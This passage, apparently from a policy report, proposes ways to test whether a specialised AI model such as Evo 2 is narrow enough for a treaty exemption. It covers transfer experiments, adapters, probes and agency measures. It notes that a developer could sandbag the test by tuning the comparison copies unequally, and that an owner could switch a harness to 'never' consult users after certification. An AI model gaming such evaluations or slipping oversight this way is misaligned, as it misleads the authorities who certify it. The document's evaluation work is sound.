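On the researchers' own graph, the value for the case in the first row is about 1,000 times, not 475. A twofold error hardly affects the scientific finding, but it could decide whether an applicant passes.

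The constants also apply only to the pairs they came from, so a tester has to measure how far a protein model transfers to law. Fitting β requires models of several sizes, which a tester with only one candidate doesn't have. The tester can still find D_T directly by training untrained copies on larger and larger amounts of legal text until one matches the candidate. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead predicts the loss itself from the amounts of earlier training and fine-tuning data. The predicted loss gives an authority more information about the finished model, because a model that learns law 50 times faster than an untrained copy may still be very bad at it.

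The experiment works best with scarce data, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1% of its best possible performance. They found that with more than about 100 million characters of Python, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when trained on text first. They call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to have fixed the parameters in a way that is hard to undo. A tester who supplied too much data could therefore find that a broadly trained model had no advantage and wrongly certify it as narrow.

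Both copies must also be tuned with equal care. Hernandez and colleagues used settings chosen for training from scratch on text, and on their smallest datasets training ended before the planned warm-up was over. A developer running the experiment to get a certificate would have an incentive to tune the untrained copy well and the candidate badly, which would make the transfer look small.

### Learning from examples in the input

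A language model can also learn a task without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. The user puts a few worked examples in the input, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. The model's parameters stay the same, so it loses what it learned once the examples are gone. When a tester gives an ordinary language model an ARC puzzle, the puzzle's grid pairs serve as the worked examples.

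If a candidate model can learn tasks outside its field in context, the ability to learn them is already in the certified model. Anyone who can send it inputs can use that ability, and there is no training run for an inspector to find. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it requires data, chips, and either a copy of the model or a service that trains it for the user. Success after fine-tuning shows what a determined owner could train the model to do. An authority should probably treat broad in-context learning as the more serious finding, because no restriction on later training would prevent its use.

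A model's failure to learn a task in context is much weaker evidence that it is narrow. Chollet and colleagues report that the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34% until early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Later that year, teams whose systems adapted to each puzzle passed 50%. Many of them fine-tuned the model on the puzzle's own examples during the test, a method between the two forms of learning. A screen that only showed examples to an unchanged model would have missed this gain. Deciding how much adaptation testers may attempt is part of elicitation.

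Hernandez and colleagues tried to measure both forms of learning on one scale. They extended their formula to a text-trained model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and estimated that before seeing any examples it already knew as much Python as an untrained network would learn from 370 million characters. Including 300 characters of examples in the input would multiply this by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative. They treated a character in the input as equal to a character of fine-tuning, and they applied the formula to models 100 times larger than any they had trained.

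### Evidence on distant domains

Python and English are very different, but Python programs contain English comments and names. Hernandez and colleagues consider the pair representative of distant subjects, but accept that other pairs, such as English and mathematics, may be further apart. They tested only Python as the target and listed more pairs as future work.

More recent evidence comes mainly from large general models. Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that AI reasoning depends on what a model knows in a way that human reasoning does not. They wrote that current systems can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from their knowledge if the underlying model knows the broader domain. If so, a model trained only on weather data should transfer poorly to law, and a list of a model's training data could tell an inspector a lot about how well it is likely to transfer.

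Results from later in 2026 complicate this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports near-perfect scores on a newer, interactive test made up of unfamiliar games, though ARC Prize does not consider saturating the test proof of general intelligence. Practice on similar games could explain some of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, on which Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on the ARC games. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on genre-specific data.

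These findings come from models trained on text about almost every subject, so they are a poor guide to specialised models. The small puzzle networks are a closer comparison, and they can learn a self-contained task without any knowledge of the world. An authority would therefore have to test whether a specialised model can learn a task outside its field, rather than assume it cannot because its training data were narrow.

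### Transfer without general ability

Some transfer has little to do with subject matter. In most sequences, some items are frequent and others rare, nearby items tend to be related, and patterns repeat. A network trained on proteins may learn to use these regularities, and its parameters may simply be a better starting point than random numbers. It could then outperform an untrained copy when both are trained on legal text, without having learned anything that resembles reasoning.

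Hernandez and colleagues tested a related explanation, that their English text contained stray Python. The large models behaved as if they had seen an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text, so the researchers mixed in that much more. If stray Python had been the whole cause, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer. The test rules out stray Python as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the models learned general statistical patterns or something more meaningful.

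To separate the effect of what the candidate knows from the effect of general regularities in its training data, an authority could train a third copy of the network on artificial sequences that have similar regularities but no subject, then fine-tune it on the same legal text. Suppose the candidate's earlier training helps as much as 10 million more characters of legal text would, and the artificial training helps as much as 8 million. The candidate's knowledge would then need to explain only the remaining 2 million. Anyone could get the benefit of the first 8 million from meaningless data, so the certified model would add little to what is already possible. It is still fair to object that a dangerous ability is dangerous wherever it came from. This objection has more force if the adapted candidate becomes competent at law, which is a reason to report its final skill alongside the comparison.

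A good specialist model ought to transfer what it has learned to nearby fields, so an authority that penalised all transfer would refuse certificates to the best scientific tools and grant them to mediocre ones.

Experts could list the neighbours in advance, but they may misjudge the distances. Hernandez and colleagues expected that if half of the earlier training data were in other programming languages, the effective data would increase more than tenfold for a model that also saw a few examples of Python. By their own estimates, the gain turned out to be smaller, and in the worked example above it was less than fourfold.

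The authority could set a safer standard by training a reference model on chemistry alone and measuring its transfer to other fields. Suppose the reference learns pharmacology as if it had 50 times the data, and contract law as if it had 3 times. An applicant with multiples of 60 and 3 looks like a good chemistry model and should keep its exemption. An applicant with 60 and 40 has learned something that chemistry does not explain. The models compared would have to be the same size. With the β that Hernandez and colleagues found, a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much transfer from the same training, so a large but genuine chemistry model would seem more general than a smaller reference only because it had more parameters.

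## Testing models that do not use natural language

A tester can ask a language model about contract law in plain English, but a DNA model cannot process the question, so a score of zero may reflect its interface rather than its ability. A tester who measured breadth with exam questions would certify nearly every scientific model as narrow without having tested what it can do.

The largest version of Evo 2, a genomic model from the non-profit Arc Institute and the chip company Nvidia, would have been illegal to train under the draft treaties without an exemption. Evo 2 learned from the DNA of more than 100,000 species and can identify disease-causing mutations in human genes, according to the press release *With Evo 2, AI can model and design the genetic code* (2026). The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the four chemical letters A, C,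 G and T. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) puts its training at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the treaties' cap. By the same rule of thumb, the 7-billion-parameter version took about 10^23 FLOP, which is within the monitored band, and the 1-billion version took about 6 × 10^21, which needs no approval.

Other scientific models have quite different inputs and outputs. The table compares Evo 2 with EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 and two Google DeepMind models, AlphaFold 3 (built with Isomorphic Labs) and the weather model GraphCast.

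| Model | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | A string of up to a million nucleotides | Probabilities for the next nucleotide, and so new DNA |
| ESM3 | A partly blank description of a protein: its amino acids, shape and function keywords | The missing parts |
| AlphaFold 3 | A list of molecules, such as proteins, DNA and drugs | The position of each atom when the molecules bind |
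| GraphCast | Two recent states of the atmosphere on a global grid | The state six hours later |

Testers should also run the language tests on any model that accepts text. For models that don't, they have four options: encode a task from outside the model's domain in the symbols it already uses, train a small adapter while leaving the model unchanged, examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the whole model.

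### Writing a foreign task in the model's own symbols

Breslow and colleagues tested whether a model of DNA can learn in context, as language models do. They used puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one string of eight bits (zeros and ones) into another, for instance by reversing it or by copying its last bit to every position. They built 100 rules from 30 basic operations.

The researchers encoded each puzzle for Evo 2 by picking two nucleotides at random to stand for 0 and 1, and a third to separate the examples. For example, if A stands for 0 and C for 1, the string 01011100 becomes ACACCCAA. If the rule is to flip every bit, the answer is 10100011, which becomes CACAAACC. Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 such pairs followed by a new string, and the model had to produce all eight nucleotides of the answer correctly. The researchers gave the same puzzles to Qwen3, a family of language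 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with random digits in place of nucleotides.

| Model | 1 example | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1% | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 14.5% | 25.2% | 41.0% |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | 15.0% | 26.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0% | 22.9% | 33.8% |

The scores with one example are mostly luck, because about a quarter of the correct answers are all zeros or all ones and the models often produce such strings. But the models improve steadily with more examples, while always giving the most common answer among the examples does no better, so the models must be learning how the answer depends on the input.

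So training on DNA alone produced some ability to pick up rules unrelated to biology. The ability is modest, since the rules are tiny and Evo 2's accuracy falls to around 20% on those where all eight input bits matter. Denying a certificate to any model with in-context learning outside its field would exclude Evo 2, which seems too strict. The 7-billion-parameter version does as well as the 40-billion one, although it was trained with less than a twentieth of the computation, so a compute cap would not have caught this ability.

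Qwen3, the general model, did worse than Evo 2, the narrow one. On the rule that copies the input, Evo 2 scored 62.5% and Qwen3 12.5%. Qwen3 copies strings easily when the examples contain arrows and line breaks, and its scores rose sharply whenever the researchers used ordinary zeros and ones. Breslow and colleagues accept that their format may favour Evo 2, which was trained on long strings of very few symbols. They present the result as proof that Evo 2 can learn in context, not as a ranking of the two models. A certification test that uses an unfamiliar encoding can miss most of what a general model can do.

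An encoding can also make a task impossible to solve. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) found such a fault in published test software. The software cut arithmetic problems of 500 to 2,000 symbols down to 512 and left out the closing brackets, so no model could have solved the long ones. A tester can guard against this by writing an ordinary program that decodes and solves each problem.

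### Reprogramming and small adapters

When a hand-made encoding fails, a tester can search for a better one automatically. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) did this with six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They placed a small picture from a new task, such as counting squares, in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with adjustable colours. They also let ten of the photograph categories stand for the ten possible answers, so that "white shark" might mean three squares and "ostrich" ten. Then they adjusted the border until the network gave the right answers. They used the same border for every picture and never changed the network's parameters.

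With the right border, the networks counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy, recognised handwritten digits with 95.0% to 97.5%, and sorted small colour photographs into ten classes with 59% to 69%. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 97% when the researchers shuffled the pixels to remove any resemblance to photographs, such as shared edges and curves, that might have made the task easier.

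The same method worked poorly on five of the six untrained networks, which scored between 10% and 45% on the digits, where guessing gives 10%. The sixth reached 93%. A tester who used only the sixth as a control would have concluded that training made almost no difference. Elsayed and colleagues also point out that untrained networks may fail because of problems such as badly scaled random parameters, rather than because they lack useful structure.

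Later researchers repurposed photograph networks to classify DNA and to sort text by topic, according to *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022). To certify a genomic model, a tester would have to do the opposite and repurpose a DNA model for text. A string of nucleotides has no equivalent of adjustable colours, but *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) replaced them with a learned rule for substituting symbols. One version of this attack trains on the model's answers alone, which would help a tester without access to the parameters. The original border method would suit a weather model well. The tester could draw a digit as a patch of warm and cold air, adjust the rest of the map, and read the answer from the forecast temperatures at ten chosen places.

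An adapter with its own trainable layers gives the tester more freedom. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They froze the layers that do most of the computation and trained new input and output layers, along with the parameters that encode position and some that rescale signals inside the network. In one task, the trained parameters made up 0.086% of the total. They tested the model on seven tasks outside language, including bit puzzles, images and the classification of proteins by shape, and reported that it performed about as well as transformers fully trained on each task.

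That claim did not hold up. Lu and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, for nearly all their tasks. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and kept the best result for each version of the model.

| Version of GPT-2 | List arithmetic | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
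|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Trained on text, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Untrained, then fully trained on the task | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Trained on text, then fully trained on the task | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Frozen models did worse than fully trained ones on every task. But earlier training on text improved the frozen model's results in all four columns, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so some of what GPT-2 learned from language is useful for images and arithmetic.

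Careful tuning reduced that benefit on one task and increased it on another. Training on text improved digit recognition by 6.3 points in the original experiment, but by 0.5 after tuning. For photographs presented one pixel at a time, the gain grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. A tester who skipped the tuning could therefore overestimate a model's transfer on the first task and miss most of it on the second.

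### Telling the adapter's work from the model's

If a DNA model with an adapter sorts contracts correctly, the adapter may have learned to do it with little help from the model. In an extreme case, Zhong and Andreas (2024, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*) filled small transformers with random numbers and trained only the embeddings. Embeddings are the tables that turn symbols into numbers at the input and numbers back into symbols at the output. These networks scored 100% on four tasks: adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199, finding the value that follows a marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance.

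The width of the random part made a large difference. With 1,024 numbers for each symbol, the untrained network solved every remainder problem, but with 16 it solved 1.3%. A wide random network seems to contain so many different computations that an adapter can usually be trained to use one that solves the task. Success at arithmetic through an adapter is therefore no evidence that the candidate learned arithmetic.

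Tasks that rely on stored facts are more informative. When Zhong and Andreas trained networks to memorise arbitrary pairings of numbers, a fully trained transformer recalled 80.5% of them, while a random transformer with trained embeddings recalled 4.5%. An adapter can use a procedure that a random network already contains, but it has to store facts itself and has little room for them.

A recent proof leads to a similar conclusion. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a soft prompt, a list of numbers that the user puts in front of the input. They prove that with the right soft prompt, almost any random one-layer transformer can approximate any function in a broad class. In their construction, each entry in the prompt stores one example x_i and its answer y_i. For a new input x, the network returns approximately:

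f(x) = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

This is an average of the stored answers, with more weight on the examples closest to x. The setting h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The network only computes the average, and everything specific to the task is in the prompt.

A complicated task needs a long prompt. For a function of moderate smoothness whose input varies in d independent ways, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the length of the prompt. Halving that squared error takes a prompt about 2.8 times as long when d is 1, and 64 times as long when d is 10. A tester who keeps the adapter small therefore limits how much of the task it can hold.

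Several checks help show how much of a score comes from the adapter, the network's design and its training. The tester can remove the model and connect the adapter's input layer directly to its output layer. Lu and colleagues note that a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels recognises about 92% of the digits, so a frozen model that reaches 98% has added six points at most. The tester can also restrict the adapter to one symbol at a time, as they did, so that only the frozen model can combine information from different parts of the input. Finally, the tester should run the same adapter on several untrained copies of the candidate. Suppose the adapter alone scores 70% on contracts, the untrained copies average 80% and vary by 4 points, and the candidate scores 83%. The network's design accounts for about 10 points, and the candidate's 3-point lead over the untrained copies could be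 due to chance.

### Probing and full fine-tuning

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A tester feeds encoded contracts to the frozen model, records the numbers that one layer produces, and trains the probe to predict each contract's type from them. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information that separates the types, although the model may not use it.

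Untrained networks often do well here too. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) ran probes on models of the brain's electrical activity and on untrained copies of them. The untrained copy did at least as well as the trained model for three of six models at identifying sleep stages and three of six at identifying emotions. The scores of two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115 (0.857 against 0.741). A gain of a few hundredths over a single untrained copy is therefore no evidence of transfer.

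Those tasks were in the models' own field. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports something similar for models that analyse measurements over time. Training improved accuracy by an average of only 2.58 percentage points, and the untrained version won 53 of 183 comparisons. If a method barely detects a model's training in its own field, its failure to detect transfer to law is almost no evidence that transfer is absent. Every test should therefore include a task from the candidate's own field, on which the candidate ought to beat its untrained copies.

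Fully fine-tuning both the candidate and an untrained copy, as Hernandez and colleagues did in their Python experiment, can hide transfer. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) adapted a physics model called MORPH to a new kind of input. With the core of the model frozen, the error on one task was 4.7% for the pretrained version and 35.8% for the untrained one. After full fine-tuning, the errors were 1.15% and 1.09%. Pretraining had clearly taught the model something useful, but an untrained network could learn it just as well from the task's own data. For a second physics model, pretraining still gave an advantage on the same task after full fine-tuning (0.15% error against 0.20%).

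The frozen comparison measures what the candidate already contains, and the fully trained one measures how much work that saves an owner who is willing to train it. An authority needs both, and it should run full fine-tuning with small and large amounts of data because the advantage of earlier training tends to shrink as data grows.

### A protocol for Evo 2

A tester could combine these methods into one test of the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2, with genomics as its declared field. The design below is a proposal based on the published experiments.

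1. **Choose the tasks.** The outside tasks could be sorting contract clauses by type, telling working computer code from broken code, recognising handwritten digits, and predicting from a month of temperatures whether the next day will be warmer. The bit-string puzzles make a fifth. The home task is recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Breslow and colleagues found that the 7-billion version improved on this task from 48.2% with one example to 68.6% with 256, where guessing gives 50%.
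2. **Encode them.** Four nucleotides have 256 possible combinations, enough for every character in ordinary computer text. A clause of 1,000 characters then takes 4,000 nucleotides, and nearly 250 labelled clauses fit into Evo 2's input. A black-and-white digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784. The tester changes the code at random between trials and checks with an ordinary program that each encoded problem is still solvable.
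3. **Test with examples only.** The tester puts labelled examples in the input, starting with one and doubling the number, and leaves the model unchanged. The tester then repeats the run with the labels shuffled. On the promoter task, shuffling the labels of 16 examples cut accuracy from 63.6% to 50.2%, which shows that the model had been learning from them.
4. **Add adapters and probes.** The tester freezes Evo 2 and trains a small input and output layer for each task, then does the same with at least five untrained copies, and with the adapter alone. All of them get the same data and the same range of learning rates. Probes on the internal layers can show whether useful information is present but fails to reach the output.
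5. **Fine-tune everything.** The candidate and the untrained copies train in full on a small and a large set of data. The expense may force the tester to use fewer tasks here.
6. **Run the positive controls.** A general model such as Qwen3 takes the same tasks twice, once in ordinary text and once in the nucleotide code. The text run confirms that the tasks are solvable, and the coded run measures how much ability the encoding hides.

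Qwen3 is an imperfect control because its design differs from Evo 2's. A better control would be a copy of Evo 2 that the tester has trained on a large amount of encoded general text to broaden its abilities. If the test doesn't detect an ability the tester added, it can't be used to qualify a candidate for the exemption.

The table shows how to interpret the adapter and fine-tuning results for one outside task, assuming the candidate beat its untrained copies on the home task. If it didn't, the tester has to fix the method first.

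| Candidate | Untrained copies | Positive controls in the same code | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Well above chance | Evidence that the candidate is confined, as far as this task goes |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The encoding or the training hides ability, so no conclusion |
| Well above chance | Equally high | Well above chance | The adapter or the network's design is enough, so the task cannot reveal what the candidate learned |
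| Well above chance | Much lower | Well above chance | Earlier training helps outside the field, which is evidence against a certificate |
| Well above chance | Much lower | Near chance | The same evidence against the candidate, but a low score from another model on this task would mean little |
| Lower than the untrained copies | Above chance | Any | Poor tuning, or earlier training that gets in the way, so tune again before deciding |

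In the examples-only step, untrained copies will almost always fail because nobody has trained them to produce answers, so shuffled labels are the more useful control. If the candidate passes with correct labels but fails with shuffled ones, an adapter cannot explain its success.

### What a null result supports

If Evo 2 stays near chance on the contracts while the deliberately broadened copy does well, the tester can conclude that any ability Evo 2 has to sort contracts is not one that this encoding, these adapters and this amount of data would reveal. This is useful because an owner with a similar budget would probably also fail to get Evo 2 to sort them. The same result with code, digits and temperatures would strengthen the case for confinement, particularly if the tasks have little in common.

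A model that fails with one encoding might succeed with a better one. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether their weaker results on colour photographs came from a limit on what a border can do or from the difficulty of finding the right one. Breslow and colleagues chose not to translate language tasks into DNA because doing so would handicap the genomic model. Contracts written in nucleotides have the same problem, so a failure on them is weaker evidence than a failure on the bit strings, which are about equally foreign to both kinds of model.

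A null result can also mean that the candidate is weak in general. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that the next letter of DNA is so hard to predict that models trained on sequences alone learn little about how the letters relate to one another. If so, some genomic models would fail the outside tasks because they had learned very little of anything. Poor performance on the home task would identify the worst of these models. But a successor with better training data might transfer far more to the outside tasks, so the null result should not be applied to it.

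The evidence will be weakest for models like AlphaFold 3. Its input has no obvious place for a series of worked examples, and its output is a set of atomic positions. A tester would have to build elaborate adapters for both, and might fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Anyone who wants to misuse the model faces the same difficulty, but an owner can spend years looking for an adapter that a tester did not find in a few weeks. Once somebody publishes one that works, everyone else with a copy of the model can use it.

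## Testing for agentic ability

The tests for breadth and transfer measure what a model can answer or learn to answer. A certificate also has to support the claim that the model lacks agency, or at least cannot act on its own outside its declared field. Agentic ability is hard to test because much of what an agent can do comes from its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

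### Four dimensions of agency

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides agency into four dimensions and grades each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, and the grade depends on where it acts. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it works through people and 3 in the physical world. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new ones. Generality ranges from a single task to all human cognitive work.

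| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The self-driving car scores at least as high as Claude on everything except generality. If an authority added up the four scores and set a limit of 13, it would pass Claude (13) and refuse the car (14), although the treaty drafters want to exempt self-driving cars and stop general models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the scores separate, and an authority would have to do the same.

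A narrow agent such as the car is designed to act for itself, so a tester needs to find out whether its ability to act stays within driving. With a general predictor, such as a language model that only completes text, the tester needs to find out how easily somebody could turn it into an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the profile of one underlying model can vary hugely with its tools and environment, and an owner can add tools without a training run that an inspector would notice. A developer therefore can't justify an exemption for a general model by showing that it takes no actions.

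### Measuring agents by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of agentic ability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 software and research tasks, from choices that take a second to projects that take up to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and estimated the rest. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes:

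p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the time people take to do it. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so Kwa and colleagues call h the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty by how long people take, and the agent usually finishes faster. The parameter β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

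Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that β, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. It would still complete about one in ten tasks that take people 26 hours, which matters if a single success could do serious harm.

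OpenAI's GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, while its o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. METR's current estimates, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its horizon at 16 hours or more but warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the newer set take eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026). As the best models complete more of the set, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. In a post on those choices, METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

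The measure has another weakness near the bottom of the scale, where an applicant for a narrow exemption should be. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's tasks. They found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. A legal limit of ten minutes would fall within this range, so a trivial difference in ability between two models could decide which one passed.

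METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so for most applicants they would test ability outside the declared field. A good result on these tasks does not carry over to every other kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only one to three minutes on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, such as those without clear feedback.

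The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. A rule that set a limit in hours would have to specify which people to time.

### Inspecting the code around the model

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) grade an agent on five attributes by reading the code of its harness, without running the agent.

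| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | A fixed set of tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | A protected container on the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | A fixed order of steps | A flexible order with a limit on steps | No set end |
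| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Much of the rating depends on individual settings. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, the setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers rated ten AutoGen applications. Eight could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, probably the attribute that matters most to an authority. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

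Reading the code is inexpensive, and the agent can't do damage during the test. But an inspector can't see behaviour that appears only in use, and a human in the loop can make a system look more closely supervised than it is. Cihon and colleagues describe systems in which one agent talks to the user while others work unsupervised. The ratings also cover the harness only as it is on the day of inspection. After certification, an owner could change a setting from "always" to "never" in a few seconds. Inspection is therefore better suited to checking whether an owner still meets the conditions of a certificate than to finding out what the model could do.

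### Goal-directed behaviour in simple environments

A third approach looks for evidence of a goal in what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps them to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is how much better the second prediction is. For a single decision among n options:

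MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

p_β(a|s) = exp(β × U(a,s)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′,s))

The sum runs over every available action a′. U(a,s) is how well action a serves the goal in situation s, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. This β is the assumed competence and is unrelated to METR's β. When β is zero, the predicted choice is random, and as β grows, the predicted system chooses the best action more reliably.

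Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The β that predicts this best also gives the mouse an 80% chance of choosing the cheese. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. The average for a random prediction is log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

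MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, MEG fell towards zero. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so an authority could not apply the same MEG limit to different environments.

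MEG depends on which outcomes the tester measures, so it may be misleadingly low if a system pursues something the tester did not think to include. Conversely, any system that always responds to a given situation in the same way can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in calculating a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Calculating MEG may also be impractical in large environments, and the tester must be able to run different strategies there.

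Of the three methods, only MEG measures behaviour without needing language. METR's agents have to read instructions and write code, which a weather model cannot do. Code inspection doesn't require language either, but the AutoGen settings would be no use for most scientific software, so inspectors would have to draw up a new list. A tester needs only a set of choices and their consequences to calculate MEG. A model that produces forecasts has no moves to choose from, so the tester would need an adapter that turns its outputs into moves. The tester would then also need the untrained copies from the transfer tests.

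### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games mentioned earlier, is closer to a direct test of agency. The player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, learn its rules, infer the goal and carry out a plan. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The other setting in the table, reasoning effort, controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

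| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Changing the harness involved no further training. In the standard harness, the model seems to have spent much of its effort working out again what it had already learned.

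Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game in OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but the later results for Astra come from ARC Prize.

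Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

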